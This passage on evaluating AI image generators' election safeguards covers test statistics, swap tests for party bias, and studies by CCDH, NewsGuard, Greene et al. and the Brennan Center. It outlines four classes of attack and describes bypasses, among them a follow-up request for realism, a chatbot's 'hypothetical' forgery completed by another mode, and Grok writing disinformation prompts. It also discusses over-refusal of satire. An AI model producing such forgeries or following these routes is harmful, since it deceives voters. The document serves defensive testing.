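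where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, *n* is the number of requests, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. If testers repeated the whole test many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.

| Requests | Carried out | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 60 | 48 | 68% to 88% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% |

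Testers also need to send each request several times. Image generators usually start from random noise, and the assistants in front of them choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal and then a picture. But repeated runs of one request tend to have similar results, so they add less information than new requests would. With *k* requests and *m* runs of each, the equivalent number of independent requests is

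$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same request. If it is 0.6, then 60 requests sent five times each are worth about 88 independent requests, not 300.

Repeated runs are still useful because they show what a user can get by trying again. Suppose a tool refuses a forbidden request 80 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent. Someone who sends the request five times then has a probability of $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67 per cent, of succeeding at least once. A tool that always refuses four-fifths of forbidden requests and always carries out the rest has the same average refusal rate, but repeating a request doesn't change the result. A test that sends each request once can't distinguish the two tools because it measures only that average.

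### Swapping the politician

In a swap test, testers send the same request twice, changing only the politician. The 180 requests form 90 pairs. Testers run each request five times, record the tool's most common decision on each, and look for pairs in which it treated the two politicians differently.

Suppose the tool refuses only Keller's side in 10 pairs, refuses only her opponent's side in 5, and treats both sides alike in the other 75. If the tool were fair, each of the 15 uneven pairs would be equally likely to go against either side, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 would occur about 30 per cent of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence of bias. A split of 12 to 3 would be much stronger evidence, since a fair tool would produce one at least that uneven only 3.5 per cent of the time.

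Keller and her opponent differ in more than party. He is a man, he may be better known, and he may have filled in an opt-out form. If a tool treated the two differently, testers who compared only them couldn't tell why. Testers need perhaps a dozen politicians from each party, matched for office and fame. They could also upload a photograph of an invented candidate and change only the party's name on the podium. This would isolate the effect of party but miss any bias for or against a particular famous person.

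### Four kinds of attack

Plain requests show what a casual user can get from a tool. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get past the safeguards, shows what a determined one can get. The known attacks on image tools fall into four broad classes:

- **Indirect description.** The user conveys who or what the picture should show without the words that a filter looks for.
- **Uploaded photographs.** The picture identifies the person, so the text doesn't have to.
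- **Several steps.** The user reaches a forbidden picture through a series of requests that each look acceptable.
- **Several tools.** One tool makes part of the picture and another finishes it.

Testers should report a separate rate for each class, because each needs a different fix. A better face matcher might stop some uploads but would not stop a gradual series of edits. Testers should also share the exact wording of successful attacks with the company and other researchers rather than publish it, because a public list would help forgers as much as engineers.

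Red-teaming can't show how often people misuse a tool, and Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, note that it may not reflect how people use these systems. They cite research suggesting that most misleading political content on social media comes from ordinary users rather than organised influence campaigns. A test of plain requests is therefore at least as informative about everyday harm as red-teaming.

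### Image tests from the 2024 campaign

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* describes one of the first such tests. In early 2024, researchers gave 40 text prompts each to Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. The tools failed in 41 per cent of the 160 runs overall. Midjourney failed in 65 per cent, but that figure comes from only 40 runs, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 50 to 78 per cent. The other three tools failed in about a third of their runs on average.

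The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) found the tools particularly weak at refusing requests for false pictures about voting, while only some were weak at refusing requests for pictures of candidates. Filters that block politicians' names are a likely reason, since a request for a picture of discarded ballots contains no name.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, gave three tools 20 prompts from its database of provably false stories. Grok produced misleading pictures for 16 of the prompts, Midjourney for 9 and OpenAI's DALL·E for 2. Twenty prompts are enough to show that Grok was much more permissive than DALL·E, but the gap between Grok and Midjourney is less certain.

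Greene and colleagues ran a far larger test based on news headlines. They chose 25 headlines about each of eight American politicians from a mix of reputable and unreliable news sites. A language model turned each headline into a description of a photograph, then wrote a reworded version, giving 400 prompts. The researchers' program sent all 400 to three services every week for 18 weeks, from early August to the end of November 2024.

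| Service | Requests | Blocked | Blocked the other wording too | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (DALL·E 3) | 7,200 | 1,227 (17.0%) | 25% | Generally 15% to 20% a week |
| Stability AI | 7,200 | 1,063 (14.8%) | 96% | Almost none, then about 64% around the election |
| StarryAI | 7,200 | 0 | Not applicable | None |

OpenAI and Stability AI blocked similar shares of prompts, but OpenAI also rewrote the prompts it didn't block. Every original prompt named a politician, and only 1 per cent of the rewritten ones did. Most of that 1 per cent had turned JD Vance into a man whose first name was Vance. A prompt about Tim Walz campaigning around the country became one about an unnamed white politician, so a user would have received a campaign picture without Walz. A tester who counted only refusals would have concluded that OpenAI let 83 per cent of the requests through, although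 the image model almost never received the politician's name.

OpenAI's blocks also depended heavily on wording. When it blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked the other only 25 per cent of the time. Greene and colleagues think the automatic rewriting probably caused this. When one of the two companies blocked a prompt, the other also blocked it about 10 per cent of the time, roughly what would happen if they had blocked prompts at random.

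These figures can't be converted into rates of harmful compliance or wrongful refusal, because the researchers didn't sort the prompts into permitted and forbidden. The prompts ranged from Governor Josh Shapiro looking thoughtful in an office to Kamala Harris staging a coup against Joe Biden. A refusal of the Shapiro prompt would be harder to defend than the refusal of the Harris prompt, which was arguably right.

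### The same request at different companies

By October 2025, whether someone could get a realistic picture of a politician depended mainly on which company's tool they used. In the Tow Center's protest test, Grok drew all fifteen public figures and ChatGPT drew only about half. Meta AI declined only Taylor Swift, one of the people Google's Gemini had just begun to draw, according to CJR. Even OpenAI's own products differed, since ChatGPT drew people whom Sora would show only with their permission.

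The Brennan Center studied false evidence about voting instead of famous faces. Its study ran from February to August 2026, and co-author Lawrence Norden explained the method to Hendrix. The researchers started from familiar falsehoods, such as claims that mail ballots can't be trusted. They asked chatbots how to make supporting material as convincing as possible, and all of the chatbots helped. They then asked for a hundred ready-made prompts. Most chatbots refused, but Grok replied that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities and wrote them. In later runs it wrote the prompts without that remark.

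The researchers gave these prompts to the image tools, and every tool made some convincing fakes. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that they tested six image generators. The pictures included one of someone stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box and one of a made-up raid on a voter registration drive. Some tools added persuasive details unprompted, such as government seals and real officials.

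Norden said each tool produced "at least a decent number" of deceptive items, which isn't precise enough to rank the companies. The prompts were also unusually demanding, because the researchers designed them with a chatbot's help to be convincing. The study is good evidence that a motivated person could get a fake from any of the six tools, but it isn't good evidence of how often an ordinary request would succeed.

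Some disagreement between companies is healthy, because it keeps any one of them from deciding what counts as an acceptable joke. If one tool won't draw a rude cartoon of Keller, another might. But disagreement also helps forgers, who need only one permissive tool. If six tools each refused a forgery 80 per cent of the time, and their decisions were unrelated, someone who tried all six would get it from at least one of them 74 per cent of the time. Companies should therefore aim to agree on a short list of serious cases, such as a realistic fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn, and can reasonably differ on the rest.

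### Changes over time

Stability AI blocked almost nothing until the last week of October 2024. Then its block rate rose 85-fold within a week, to about 64 per cent, and stayed high until two weeks after the election. It reached 96 per cent for the four politicians on the presidential tickets and 31.5 per cent for the other four. Nearly all of the company's 1,063 blocks must have come from those few weeks, so its overall rate of 14.8 per cent doesn't describe any period of the test. Greene and colleagues saw no clear change in its written policy. The result of a single test would have depended on its date, because the tool went from having almost no restrictions on politicians in mid-October to being one of the strictest a week or so later.

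Tightening a filter in the weeks before a vote can be reasonable, but satirists also have the most to say then. A company that does this should announce the dates, so that a cartoonist who is refused knows why and when the restriction will end.

The Brennan Center repeated its image tests in October 2026. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reported that only OpenAI had made real improvements in safety. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although it garbled some of the text. Gemini's pictures had become more realistic and no longer carried a visible watermark, but they kept an invisible one. The other tools had changed little.

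Meta AI's reversal could mean that the company loosened its rules, that a new model applied the old rules differently, or that the April refusal was due to chance. Repeated runs in both months would have helped rule out the last explanation. OpenAI's change is easier to interpret because the company announced its cartoon policy that month and the results matched the announcement.

### Two October results about OpenAI

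Days after the Brennan Center praised OpenAI, NewsGuard reported an 80 per cent failure rate for the company's pictures of midterm candidates. The two results are compatible because the Brennan Center's prompts concerned election fraud, which OpenAI's cartoon policy covers, while NewsGuard's concerned candidates, whom the policy doesn't mention. In 2024, by contrast, the Center for Countering Digital Hate had found better protection for candidates than for voting. OpenAI seems to have strengthened its protection for voting after relaxing its protection for candidates.

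If NewsGuard used 20 prompts, as in its earlier test, the confidence interval for its figure is 58 to 92 per cent. Even with only 10 prompts, the lower end would be 49 per cent, far above the 10 per cent that DALL·E scored in the earlier test, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of it may be due to the different kinds of false story used in the two tests, but OpenAI also stopped blocking adult public figures as a class in March 2025.

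NewsGuard's result is also very different from the 0.35 per cent that OpenAI reported in September for political pictures from one version of its model. OpenAI counted pictures that broke its policy and put many fabricated depictions of real people in a separate category, whereas NewsGuard counted pictures that conveyed a false claim. A company can therefore report almost no failures while outsiders report many, and both can be accurate about what they measured. For a test to be useful, testers have to state whose rule they are applying, and ideally they should publish the pictures so readers can judge them.

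Journalists' single attempts are even harder to interpret. In *ChatGPT's Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, Pearl (2026) described asking Gemini and ChatGPT for the same realistic picture of ballot fraud. Gemini refused, although the Brennan Center had just found that Gemini's safeguards had weakened. ChatGPT drew a cartoon, as OpenAI had promised, but produced a realistic version when Pearl asked for one. A CNET reporter had earlier tried the same kind of follow-up with a different scene, and ChatGPT refused. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes* also reported a successful trial of the cartoon measure.

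Pearl's result proves that the protection could fail, but not how often. One failure in the two follow-up requests by Pearl and CNET is consistent with a true failure rate from about 9 to 91 per cent. Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of elections, told CNET that the aim was to "degrade the evidentiary value of an image" and add friction for bad actors. By that standard, an occasional failure may be tolerable, but failure in half of all attempts would not be. Nobody outside the company has published enough runs to tell which is closer to the true rate.

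### Fast and slow modes

The Brennan Center's attempts to make a fake government memo showed that two modes of one product can apply the same policy differently. In the spring, ChatGPT's slower mode would make only a clearly fictional version, which Norden said it offered to attribute to a "Department of Hypothetical Security". The offer was sensible in itself, but it gave the researchers a nearly finished forgery, and the faster mode then completed it.

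The two modes still differed in October, when the faster one returned a cartoon and the slower one refused. This difference matters much less because neither response helps a forger. A satirist would notice it, though, because only the faster mode returned anything to publish.

Testers should record which mode they used and try to include both. Companies often reserve the slower mode for paying customers, as Ahmed notes, so testers who use only a paid account may report better safeguards than most of the public will encounter.

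### Which people a tool will depict

The Tow Center's test is the closest published equivalent of a swap test, because the researchers kept the protest scene the same and changed the person. ChatGPT drew JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York. But the test also included technology executives and other celebrities, so ChatGPT's refusals may have had more to do with profession or fame than with party. Some people may also have opted out, and outsiders can't distinguish those refusals from arbitrary ones unless the company publishes its opt-out list.

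Someone reading Greene and colleagues' data could easily mistake other differences for party bias. Only three of the 400 prompts were blocked every week, one by OpenAI and two by Stability AI, and all three concerned Democrats. However, six of the eight politicians in the study were Democrats, so three prompts chosen at random would all have concerned Democrats about 42 per cent of the time. The two that Stability AI blocked also mentioned sex, drugs or harassment, and its filter may have reacted to that content instead of the names.

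OpenAI blocked prompts about Biden more often than prompts about other politicians. But each politician had a different set of headlines, so the cause could be Biden or the stories about him. The researchers did something close to a swap test when a politician had too few headlines. They took a headline about the presidential candidate of the same party and changed the name, for example from Harris to Walz. Doing the same across parties would have allowed a direct comparison of Trump and Harris.

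Most of the politicians in these tests were also well known. If a tool can't draw a lesser-known candidate like Keller from her name, testers have nothing to measure until they upload her photograph.

### Generating a picture and editing one

The large tests used text prompts, so there is little systematic evidence about edits to real photographs. In one reporter's experience in 2025, Gemini refused to draw Donald Trump by name but drew him from an uploaded portrait. A tool could have passed every 2024 test and still have filled the empty seats behind Keller.

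In the Brennan Center's best example of an editing failure, Runway left the ballots out of a picture and Gemini then added them. A tester who stopped after the first step would have recorded a success for Runway, and testing Gemini only with text prompts would have missed its part in the forgery. The fair way to score such a sequence is to judge the final picture and record which tool made the harmful change, in this case Gemini.

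A similar failure occurred within a single tool in the case of Pearl's cartoon. ChatGPT treated the original request as one that called for a drawing, but then handled the request for realism as an ordinary change of style. In both cases, checking the finished picture might have caught the problem, since it was the kind of image that the first tool or first reply had avoided making. Tests of editing should therefore include many short sequences of two or three requests as well as single ones.

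### Satire, retouching and party

None of these tests measured how often tools refuse legitimate satire or routine retouching, and none compared matched requests about politicians from different parties. OpenAI's March 2025 system card reported wrongful refusals, but only for all subjects combined. The published voice tests have the same gap.

The gap affects how companies behave. When a tool makes a fake picture of ballot fraud, a research centre publishes the picture and newspapers report it, but when it refuses to remove the shine from a council candidate's forehead, the candidate uses other software and nobody hears about it. A company can therefore improve its published scores by refusing more requests, even if the tool becomes useless for cartoonists. Ahmed's suggestion that an outright refusal may sometimes be better than a partial one is reasonable for ballot fraud, but without data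 on satire, nobody can tell how much of it a general move towards outright refusal would block.

These tests also did not measure what viewers believe. The graders were researchers who knew the pictures were fake, and they may not judge what is convincing the same way as a voter scrolling on a phone. A better check would be to show a few hundred members of the public a sample of the results mixed with real photographs.

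A balanced test would be feasible. Greene and colleagues' program sent 21,600 requests in four months. Sending each of 180 requests five times to each of six tools would produce at most 5,400 pictures. If two graders each spent 15 seconds on every picture, their combined grading time would be 45 hours.
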